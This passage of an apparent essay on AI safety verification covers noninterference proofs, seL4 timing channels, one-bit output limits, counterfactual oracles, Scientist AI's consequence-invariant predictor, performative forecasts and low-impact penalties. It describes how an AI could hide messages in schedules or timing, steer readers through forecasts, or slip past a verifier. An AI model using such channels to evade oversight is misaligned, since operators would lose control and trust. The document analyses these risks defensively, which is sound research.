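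If the suitcase opens, the unchanged fact is that latch 2 is up, and the direct effect is that latch 1 is up. The causal law derives "open" from these two facts, so this candidate passes. If latch 2 drops, the only unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed. A one-way law does not derive "latch 2 is down" from that fact and latch 1 being up, so this candidate fails.

Their method also separates indirect effects from conditions that block an action. Suppose a model contains the constraint that the load on a line never exceeds 900 MW. This could hold because a circuit breaker cuts the power when the load gets too high, or because the equipment blocks another car from connecting. The constraint is the same in both cases, but only the breaker produces an indirect effect, so the modeller has to specify which mechanism is present.

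Michael Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997) derives indirect effects one at a time by applying causal relationships. For the suitcase, one such relationship would be "latch 1 going up causes the suitcase to open if latch 2 is up". The modeller states which facts can influence which others, and the method generates these relationships from that information and the state constraints. It then applies them until the state satisfies the constraints.

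Indirect effects can depend on the sequence of changes as well as the final state. In one of Thielscher's examples, closing a switch turns on a light bulb and also activates a relay, which opens another switch and turns the bulb off again. If a light detector registered the flash, explaining why it is on requires knowing the sequence, because the bulb is off in the final state. Similarly, a brief overload on a power grid may trip a breaker and leave customers without power even after the load has fallen back within its limit.

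All three methods derive indirect effects from laws already in the model, and none finds a missing law. If the modeller forgets the spring, each method predicts that the suitcase will stay closed when latch 1 is flipped, and gives no warning. In the charging plan, the missing law connects the published price with charging times, so the assumed 40% limit stays unchanged in the model.

The solution to the frame problem makes facts persist by default, so a model that is missing the law for an effect makes a definite prediction that the effect will not happen. A nondeterministic model can avoid this prediction by letting a fact vary freely, but the modeller has to know which facts to treat this way.

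Testing every possible law is impractical. With 1,000 facts that can be true or false, there are about 4 billion possible laws with two conditions and one result, and testing one per second would take about 126 years. Common sense would rule out most of them at once, but an omitted variable is not among the 1,000 facts, so none of the 4 billion laws includes it.

The sceptics' argument does not prove that a complete list is always impossible. The designer of a suitcase, for example, can list how its parts affect one another. The argument is strongest for outputs that reach people and systems the modeller has never examined.

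### Whether AI could find the missing laws

AI might list some of the indirect effects. Ammann proposes AI assistants that suggest parts of a world model and produce surprising counterexamples to help experts notice what they have left out. Other systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses. She would keep human experts in charge, because a fully automated process could introduce an AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions into the model.

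Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with models. He writes, in a passage quoted in Ammann's post, that many of the greatest challenges "arise earlier in the process", in modelling and specification. Some of the evidence in her reply is also about proofs. She reports that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. WorldCoder is more relevant to modelling, because this AI agent has to work out the rules of its environment as it explores and write a program that describes them.

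In 2024, language models struggled to derive indirect effects even from known laws. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ActionReasoningBench*, which covers eight planning domains and sequences of up to 19 actions. On questions that involved indirect effects, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved none, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 18.4%. These results are too old to indicate what current models can do. The benchmark also describes each domain's laws to the model, so a perfect score would show only that a model can, like Lin's method, apply a rule such as the one about the spring once somebody has stated it.

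*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) came closer to the modeller's task. People and AI systems had to work out the rules of 43 small grid worlds by acting in them, then predict hidden parts of a scene, make plans or detect a change in the rules. The 517 human participants did better than the three frontier models tested, though newer models may well have closed that gap. But a player can restart a grid world after a mistake, which an operator cannot do with a city's electricity supply.

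An AI assistant could still be very useful. A good one might have warned the grid operator that electric cars tend to charge at the same time, since this is in the published literature. An effect that nobody has observed is harder to find, because the assistant would have to infer it from more general knowledge. Even if it found no further effects, some could still exist.

### The reply that every method needs assumptions

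Supporters again argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that her approach does not obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing alone. Testers assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, but they may never state this assumption. The 40% figure in the charging model is written down, so an expert on consumer behaviour could question it.

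Review is less effective at finding laws missing from the model, because an omitted law does not appear in what reviewers read. The modeller can state the general assumption that nothing outside the model affects the variables in the specification, so that reviewers know the proof depends on it. But this assumption covers everything the modeller left out, so it doesn't help reviewers decide where to look. It also concerns only effects that return to the variables in the specification.

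A trial can reveal effects that nobody wrote down, whereas a proof covers only what its model allows. The researchers in the Alberta trial could see cars charging at the same time without a law about how owners respond to cheap hours. An operator could therefore run a trial, add what it reveals to the model and repeat the proof. The trial would still need to measure the right things, including household bills.

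## The case for limiting what an output can convey

A designer who cannot list an output's indirect effects can still restrict the output. If an AI can choose from only a few plans, it has little room to hide a message or to search for the wording most likely to persuade an operator. The tools for this come from computer security, where researchers have worked since the 1970s to stop programs from leaking information.

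### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition of noninterference. They model a computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state when a user enters a command. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who entered it, and let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. A group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if

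see(u, w) = see(u, w − G) for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

where w − G is the sequence w after deleting every command by a member of G. In other words, nobody in G′ could tell whether the members of G had done anything at all.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben share a printer that numbers its jobs and shows each user the number of their latest job. Ana prints twice and then Ben prints once, so Ben sees the number 3. If we delete Ana's commands, he sees 1. Ana therefore interferes with Ben, although she never sent him a message. Giving each user a separate counter prevents this, because Ben's number then depends only on his own commands. Interference can also go in only one direction. If Ben has his own counter but Ana's number still counts everybody's jobs, Ben interferes with Ana but she does not interfere with him.

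This model leaves out how long Ben waits for the printer, which also depends on Ana. Goguen and Meseguer assume that users can get information in ways outside the system, but they don't try to describe those ways. A proof of noninterference therefore holds only relative to a model, like every other proof in this field.

Now let G contain only an AI and let G′ contain everybody else. If the AI doesn't interfere with anyone, deleting all its outputs changes nothing that anyone sees. The AI would be perfectly confined, but nobody could use it for anything. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example with a file. If the file did not exist at the start, and the commands that create and change it do not interfere with a user, then it never exists for that user, whatever anyone writes in it.

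### Deliberate release

A useful system must deliberately release some protected information, a practice security researchers call declassification. Goguen and Meseguer's definitions allow this because a policy can forbid all interference except through a named set of commands.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes a military system in which information may flow freely from lower levels of secrecy to higher ones, but may flow down from "top secret" to "confidential" only through a trusted component called the Downgrader. These permissions are not transitive, because information may flow from top secret to the Downgrader and from the Downgrader to confidential, but not directly from top secret to confidential.

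This turned out to be hard to define. Rushby writes that Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment was incorrect and that a satisfactory one appeared only some years later. The later treatment covers everything that happens after an action. An action at the top-secret level may affect the confidential level only if the Downgrader acts in between.

The same policy would suit a verified AI. Under it, the AI's computations could affect the operator only if the verifier later released an output. But the policy specifies only the route by which the AI can affect the operator. Rushby discusses an encryption device with the same structure and remarks that specifying what the components along the permitted route must do is a separate problem.

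Deciding what to release is hard even for simple data. Suppose the grid operator publishes the total charging load but keeps each household's use private. If the total rises from 280,000 kW to 280,007 kW in a minute, and only one new customer joined in that time, readers can work out that this customer's car is probably charging. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out breaches of this kind, where someone infers protected information from information that the policy permits.

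### Counting bits

Noninterference either holds or fails. Quantitative information flow, a later branch of the field, measures how much information gets through. If an AI can choose among N outputs, its choice carries at most log₂ N bits. A choice among 1,024 outputs carries at most 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item out of 1,024.

Limiting the number of possible outputs restricts what anybody can learn from the choice of output. Suppose an observer could guess some secret with probability at most p before seeing the output. If there are N possible outputs, the probability afterwards is at most N × p, because the observer has one best guess for each possible output, and the chance that any of those N guesses is right is at most N × p. A 10-bit output can therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most about one in a thousand.

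Ammann's reply to critics, discussed in the previous section, applies this idea to AI. One worry about a powerful AI is steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. A correct circuit design could contain a message to another AI in the arrangement of its parts. Ammann proposes that the verifier require a proof of uniqueness as well as correctness. If φ is the specification and x the proposed solution, the AI would have to prove

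φ(x), and for every y, if φ(y) then y = x.

The AI can then either give the only correct answer or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

This limit holds only under further conditions. The same theorem usually has many proofs, so the verifier must check the proof and withhold it from human readers. Someone other than the AI must choose the question. If the AI can answer at any second within an hour, the choice among 3,600 moments adds almost 12 bits. The operator could prevent this by releasing every answer, or notice of a refusal, at the end of the hour.

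### Why unique answers are rare

Some problems have only one answer. A number has only one set of prime factors, and a delivery problem has only one lowest cost. But several routes may share that cost, and a company needs a route, not just the cost.

In the charging example, suppose the operator divides the 100,000 cars into ten equal groups and charges them in two shifts of five groups. Each shift adds 350 MW to the other customers' 500 MW, for a total load of 850 MW, which is within the limit. There are 252 ways to choose which five groups go first, and all of them meet the specification. An AI that makes this choice every night can convey almost 8 bits each time, or about 2,900 bits a year, enough for roughly 360 characters of text.

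More detailed plans can convey far more information. If the AI can assign each car to a shift individually, with 50,000 cars in each shift, the choice carries about 99,991 bits. A single night's schedule could then hold some 2,000 words of English without any car charging at an unsafe time.

A tie-breaking rule can make the answer unique. For example, the operator could require the valid schedule that comes first in numerical order. The AI must then prove that every earlier schedule is invalid. This is easy with 252 schedules, but for a complicated design it may be much harder than finding a design that works. The rule would also let groups 1 to 5 charge first every night, while owners in groups 6 to 10 would always have to wait. A public lottery among the valid schedules would be fairer and would also take the choice away from the AI.

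Ammann suggests a less strict alternative, which is to limit the entropy of the AI's choice. If the AI picks output i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is highest, at log₂ N, when all N outputs are equally likely. But because entropy is an average, limiting it does little to restrict what an AI can do in rare cases. For example, if an AI gives a standard answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks one of a million alternatives at random, the entropy of its output is only about 0.03 bits. A limit on the number of permitted outputs avoids this problem, and the verifier can enforce it without knowing the AI's probabilities.

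Even a true one-bit limit applies to each question separately, so an AI that answers 10,000 questions a day can convey up to 10,000 bits a day. Keeping the total low means asking few questions, or not letting answers from different occasions reach the same reader. Either restriction makes the AI less useful, and keeping answers apart would be hard in a large organisation.

A single bit can also decide something large, because the number of bits depends on how many alternatives there are, not on what is at stake. On a cold evening when the grid is nearly full, an AI could decline to provide a schedule. If all the owners then charged at once, the load would reach 1,200 MW. The one-bit limit relies on declining being a harmless default, which is true only if the operator has a safe plan for doing without an answer.

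### The AI's discretion and the output's effects

These limits restrict the AI's discretion, meaning its freedom to choose its output, but not the output's effects on the world.

Some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring a large public number. The number's prime factors are unique, so factoring passes the test of uniqueness, and an AI that publishes them exercises at most one bit of discretion. Because the public number already determines its factors, they contain no further information as information theory defines it. But anyone who has them could read the messages that the number protects. Information theory ignores how much computation an answer takes, whereas people pay for an AI largely because it can work out things that they can't.

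The charging plan with the published cheap hour is a similar example that involves no secrets. If the AI had proved that no other plan met the specification, it could not have hidden a message in the plan or chosen the plan to persuade anyone. The owners would still have set their cars to start charging at the same time, and the grid would still have failed.

Limiting an AI's discretion can still put an upper bound on the probability of harm. Suppose that a trusted process, which the AI cannot influence, draws up N plans, and that each has a probability of at most q of being harmful. Even if the AI knows which plans are harmful and always picks one if it can, the probability of harm is at most N × q, because the AI can cause harm only if at least one of the N plans is harmful. With 252 plans and a q of one in a million, the probability is at most about 0.03%.

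For the car-by-car schedules, N has about 30,000 digits, so the bound is vacuous unless q is extremely small. Any value for q is also a claim about how the world responds to a plan. Counting bits limits how far a hostile choice can multiply the risk, but someone still has to estimate that risk, and omitted variables make that difficult.

A cap on the number of outputs has the advantage of working whatever the AI's motives are. Proposals to train predictors with no stake in the outcome, by contrast, try to remove the motive for a harmful choice, so they depend on the training having worked.

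### What the seL4 proof covers

The best evidence that limits on information flow are provable in a real system comes from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel that Ammann cites as a precedent for secure software. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* a machine-checked proof that the kernel enforces a policy about which groups of programs, called partitions, may send information to which others. They believed it was the first such proof for the code of a general-purpose kernel, in this case 8,830 lines of C.

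They proved a variant of noninterference that compares two runs of the machine instead of deleting commands. Take any two states that the machine can reach, a partition p and a number of steps n. If the two states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to inform p during those steps, including p itself, then the contents of p are the same in both runs after n steps. The contents of the remaining partitions therefore cannot have affected p. The kernel runs partitions on a fixed schedule that all of them may know, so there was no point in requiring it to hide from a partition how often the others had run.

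The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly.
- Somebody has configured the system properly.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory, and only the timer can interrupt a running program.

Murray and colleagues consider these realistic, and similar restrictions are common in kernels of this type.

The work took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel's code meets its specification. The researchers also found channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so information about one partition's references could have leaked to another. The researchers prevented this by restricting how the system is set up, and proved that the restriction was enough.

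This is a better record than the methods for deriving indirect effects in the previous section would suggest. The researchers could find unknown channels through the proof because they had a complete description of the kernel and had to account for every step in it. The proof doesn't cover anything outside that description. Murray and colleagues imagine moving the kernel to a processor with extra registers (small stores for data) that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave data there for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed because its model of the hardware doesn't include those registers.

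### Why secrecy and cautious models fit together badly

If a model is a sound overapproximation of the real system, a proof in the model that the load stays within a limit also holds for the real system, but a proof of secrecy may not.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) gives the example of a function that is supposed to produce random numbers. Its specification allows any integer. A function that returns somebody's secret number meets this specification, because the secret is also an integer, but it reveals the secret.

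Murray and colleagues dealt with this by removing from the kernel's specification every open choice whose result a user could see, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months. A designer combining a nondeterministic world model with a limit on what outputs convey would have the same problem, because the world model is valuable for what it leaves open. The designer can leave open how people respond, but not how the verifier decides what to release.

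### Timing channels

The 2013 proof ruled out channels through memory but not through time. Its model measured time only in timer ticks. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that seL4's verification had no concept of time and could not support any claims about timing.

Timing can carry information because modern processors keep recently used data in caches, where programs can reach it faster. A program's speed therefore depends partly on what ran before it. The official description of a processor, which programmers and verifiers work from, leaves out the caches so that manufacturers can change them. The caches were an omitted variable in the kernel's model, and a program could affect them just by running.

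In 2013, Murray and colleagues argued that nobody could fully rule out such channels on ordinary modern hardware, only reduce their capacity. *Time Protection* (2018) was more ambitious. It argued that operating systems should prevent leaks through timing as they already do for memory, and tested a version of seL4 that tried to do this. The method either divides a piece of hardware between partitions or resets it before the next partition runs. Because the duration of a reset can itself reveal information, the system always waits as long as the longest possible reset.

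In the tests, the method was largely effective, but common processors contained some internal state that no available instruction could reset. Engineers later added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor. This allowed Buckley and colleagues to measure a channel through a copy of the kernel that two partitions shared, which had a capacity of 9.6 thousandths of a bit. Giving each partition its own copy reduced the capacity to 0.1 thousandths, which was no different from noise.

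They also proved a conditional theorem. Nobody can predict which memory addresses a processor will use and in what order, so they take the set of all addresses a partition might touch and consider every possible sequence within it. If the kernel keeps each partition to its own set, and the hardware meets a written contract, then no information passes through the timing effects in the model. The proof is a good example of a sound overapproximation that isn't vacuous. However, the theorem applies only to a single processor core and to partitions that never communicate. It also leaves out physical channels such as heat and power use.

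Partitions that do communicate are harder to isolate, even if messages may travel in only one direction. In existing versions of seL4, the time it takes to send a message can depend on the receiver's state, so the sender can learn something the policy forbids. According to Buckley and colleagues, fixing the sending time would not be enough, because the sender could still find traces in the cache. A verifier that releases an AI's outputs needs this kind of one-way channel. If the AI could observe how the receiving side reacted, it could use what it learned to choose later outputs.

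Researchers had not finished the proof by September 2026. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would work for the rest. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a talk from July 2026, stressed that the whole effort depends on the new contract with the hardware. The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) in September described the verification as ongoing, after a rethink of how to extend a key part of it to the C code. At the same meeting, Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, presented new mechanisms to make one-way messages truly one-way and listed their formal verification among the next steps. The timing problem therefore remains open 13 years after the 2013 proof, even though the system's designers control all the software, and they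 have had to ask for hardware changes too.

### What carries over to AI outputs

The seL4 work suggests that engineers could build a strong container for an AI. To see what it would achieve, let a be the output that the verifier releases, and let b be everything else about the AI's behaviour that could affect the outside world, such as its use of the cache and the moment at which it finishes. The model from the first section becomes

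x′ = f(x, u, a, b)

u′ = g(x, u, a, b)

where x again stands for the modelled variables and u for the omitted ones. A perfect container would ensure that replacing b with any other behaviour b′ changes neither result:

f(x, u, a, b) = f(x, u, a, b′)

g(x, u, a, b) = g(x, u, a, b′)

The AI could then affect the world only through its output a. This would be useful, because side channels could otherwise bypass every check on the output. But both results still depend on a, and they must, because the operator would have no reason to ask for a if replacing it with silence made no difference to anyone. An output that somebody will use cannot be noninterfering, so no container can protect the world from that intended use.

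Restricting an AI to a short list of permitted outputs also lets an operator test how people respond to each one. Testing all 252 group schedules, one per night, would take a little over eight months. The owners might change their habits during that time, so the early results could be out of date by the end. With car-by-car schedules, the operator could never test more than a tiny fraction of the plans the AI might choose.

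## The case for predictors trained without regard to consequences

Forecasts, warnings and other messages affect the world through the people who read them. Limiting what a message can convey gives an AI less room to choose wording that steers readers' reactions. Some researchers would also remove the AI's incentive to steer them, by training it so that it gains nothing from how readers react.

### The counterfactual oracle

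In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle can affect the world through its answers. If it earns a reward whenever a forecast comes true, it has a reason to pick forecasts that readers will make come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead to its release.

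In their design, a user asks for some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. One of two things then happens at random:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everybody, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated process waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

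Let E be the erasure, and let the score be S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which is highest when the answer is exactly right. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (expected value of S(F, o) given E),

because it gets nothing in all other cases. It can't change P(E), so it can only try to improve its score in an erasure. Nobody reads o in an erasure, so o cannot affect F, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because by the time they see an answer the reward is already zero. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) puts it, whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

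The argument works for answers of any length, but it requires that the oracle cannot tamper with the automated process. It also restricts which questions are useful, since asking whether a medical treatment will work helps only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also cannot put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

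Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read the forecasts.

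The counterfactual oracle is therefore designed to make forecasts that leave out the effects of people reading them. This suits warnings, because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to become self-negating. A grid operator who reads that tomorrow's load will exceed the limit can prevent it, so the forecast is useful even though it turns out false. It is less useful to an operator who wants to know what will happen once everybody has read it.

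### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that can also forecast the effects of its own answers. The predictor is the central part of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. The paper is theoretical and specifies some components only by the requirements they must meet.

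The predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating prior probabilities over causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. A separate process first labels the data by source. If someone writes on a website that a bank is safe, the dataset records that the claim appeared there, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

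Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and, less obviously, saving several versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts proved most accurate after release. Developers may add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, but nothing rewards the current predictor for influencing them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with training today's assistants to please users, which it says trains them to care about the consequences of their outputs.

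The formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose we relabel the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way.

The paper illustrates the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% below 10 and 25% above it. An invariant predictor must treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. They require only the training process to be invariant, because a partly trained predictor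 will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

### The guardrail and the theorem

Separate code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail to estimate the probability of a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, if the answer is released and if it isn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by a threshold α or more. For example, raising the probability of H from 1% to 5% adds about 1.65 to its log-odds, so the guardrail would withhold the answer if α were 1.

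This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. The threshold also applies to one answer at a time, and small increases can accumulate. If 500 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of H and the effects added up, the probability of H would rise from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the ideal posterior, with its guardrail, would keep the total increase within an acceptable limit.

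They call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than that limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

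The proof takes only a few lines once such a C exists, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose that, to cause such harm, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users, and that 1% of predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single misconception could cause many errors at once. The paper argues that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harmful predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

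Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues say. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm the claim.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what would really happen. If the dataset contains no evidence that publishing a cheap hour makes cars charge together, the posterior may give the charging plan a low probability of harm. The guardrail would then approve the plan without contradicting the theorem.

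In their paper, Bengio and colleagues address only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Their safety argument excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, as well as deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor and interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

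### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that judges a borrower to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They call a forecasting model stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that such data cannot refute the claim that the model is the best.

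The most accurate model need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where X is either 1 or −1, μ is the coin's own bias, θ determines the forecast 1/2 + θX, and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε), but the model with the smallest squared error has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin does land heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the smallest error is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggeration reduces the error because it makes the outcome more predictable. A predictor that developers reward for accuracy after release therefore has a motive to influence the world, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent.

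More than one forecast can be accurate. Here is an invented example. If the published chance that a bank will fail is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If the forecast is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. A forecast q is accurate if it equals the chance of failure after its own publication:

q = P(failure | the published forecast is q).

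Both 5% and 90% are fixed points of this equation. If a regulator published 5% for each of 100 such banks, about 5 would fail, and if it published 90%, about 90 would. Its forecasts would look perfectly calibrated either way, but publishing 90% would cause about 85 more failures.

There may also be no accurate forecast. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), this can happen when decision-makers act once a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of failure is 30% or more, and the actual chance is 10% with a rescue and 60% without. Every forecast below 30% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high.

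### Who chooses between accurate forecasts

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria that people have audited. It may prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of H, so if H is the bank's failure, it would publish 5%. If no forecast is accurate, it may publish one that comes close. In the rescue example, the smallest gap is 20 percentage points, at a forecast of 30%, so a rule meant only to reduce error would trigger the rescue.

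This arrangement is sensible because a regulator can read the rule and object to it before anybody uses it, which would be much harder if the choice were hidden inside a neural network. But the rule protects only against harms that the designers included in H. If H covers only physical injuries, there may be no safety reason for the scaffold to choose 5%. Depositors might also learn that the scaffold always publishes the calmer forecast and trust its forecasts less, which would change how they respond.

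*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests a different rule. It says the choice can be made without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". One natural reading is that this means the most uncertain forecast, the one closest to 50%. In the bank example that is 90%, so a rule designed to be neutral would still cause the run.

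Both rules require the predictor to predict accurately how depositors would respond to each possible forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training it only to estimate how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, without rewarding it for the answer it would choose. They say getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. If nobody has published a 90% forecast for a bank, the data may contain little evidence about what would happen if someone did.

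The scaffold could also publish nothing. But if the regulator publishes a forecast every month, depositors may take a missing one as a sign of trouble. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the Scientist AI design neglects the consequences of success and will run into the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents. It also raises a philosophical difficulty with the idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this second objection, because its predictor treats its own published answers as events with effects. The bank example gives some support to the first objection, since more people would probably read and act on the answers of a more successful predictor.

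In *AI Safety* in September 2026, Lu and Bengio wrote that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, but they still recommended combining it with independent verification, monitoring and human approval. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the design, compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison works for motives, but unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a bank failure can help to cause the event it predicts.

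The counterfactual oracle has the same difficulty. Suppose rumours have already started, so that the bank has a 35% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 35%. Once the regulator publishes this figure, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 90%. The oracle had no incentive to cause a run, but its answer still caused one, so the regulator has to find out how depositors will respond before it publishes the forecast.

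## The case for a general limit on side effects

A predictor with no motive to cause harm can still cause it, as with the forecast of a bank failure. Some researchers therefore want to limit how much an AI changes the world, whatever its motives. Most disasters change many things at once, so an AI that changes very little would avoid them, and designers would not have to foresee or list each one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes this as adding "do nothing else" to the AI's task, and says that low impact is hard to formalize.

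### Measuring change with billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI that maximizes

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that a huge success cannot outweigh a huge impact.

The proposed baseline is a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal would travel through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares the likely future if the signal arrives (X) with the likely future if it does not (¬X).

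Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison must ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They don't choose these facts for their importance. The idea is that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is the whole list of values, one version of the penalty is

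R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|, taken over every possible list v.

This version can miss large changes. Suppose V contains 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a 50% chance of being true, and the AI makes one of them certain, such as the result of an election. Each possible list of answers had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ before, and none has more than twice that now, so R is still about 10⁻³⁰. Comparing each fact separately would give a change of 0.5 for the one the AI fixed. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest other measures, including how much turning on the AI changes the prospects of any of a wide range of goals.

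The weight μ is hard to set. A designer could start with a very large value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next step down might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also explores ways to get large benefits from low-impact AIs. In one example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each computes one coordinate and is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss even if the coordinate were right, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count as low-impact.

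### Relative reachability

A more practical measure looks at what an action makes impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how easily an agent can get from state x to state y as

reach(x, y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ, which is at most 1, makes slower routes count for less. If γ = 1, this is just the probability of getting there at all. The penalty for being in state s when the baseline is state b is

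d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

with the sum running over all |S| states y. It is the average loss of reachability. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β is a weight like μ.

For example, a robot is in a room of three by three squares with a crate in the middle. The robot can push the crate but not pull it. We track only the crate's position, which gives nine states, and set γ = 1. From the centre, the robot can get the crate to any square. Once the crate is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and once the crate is in a corner, the robot cannot move it.

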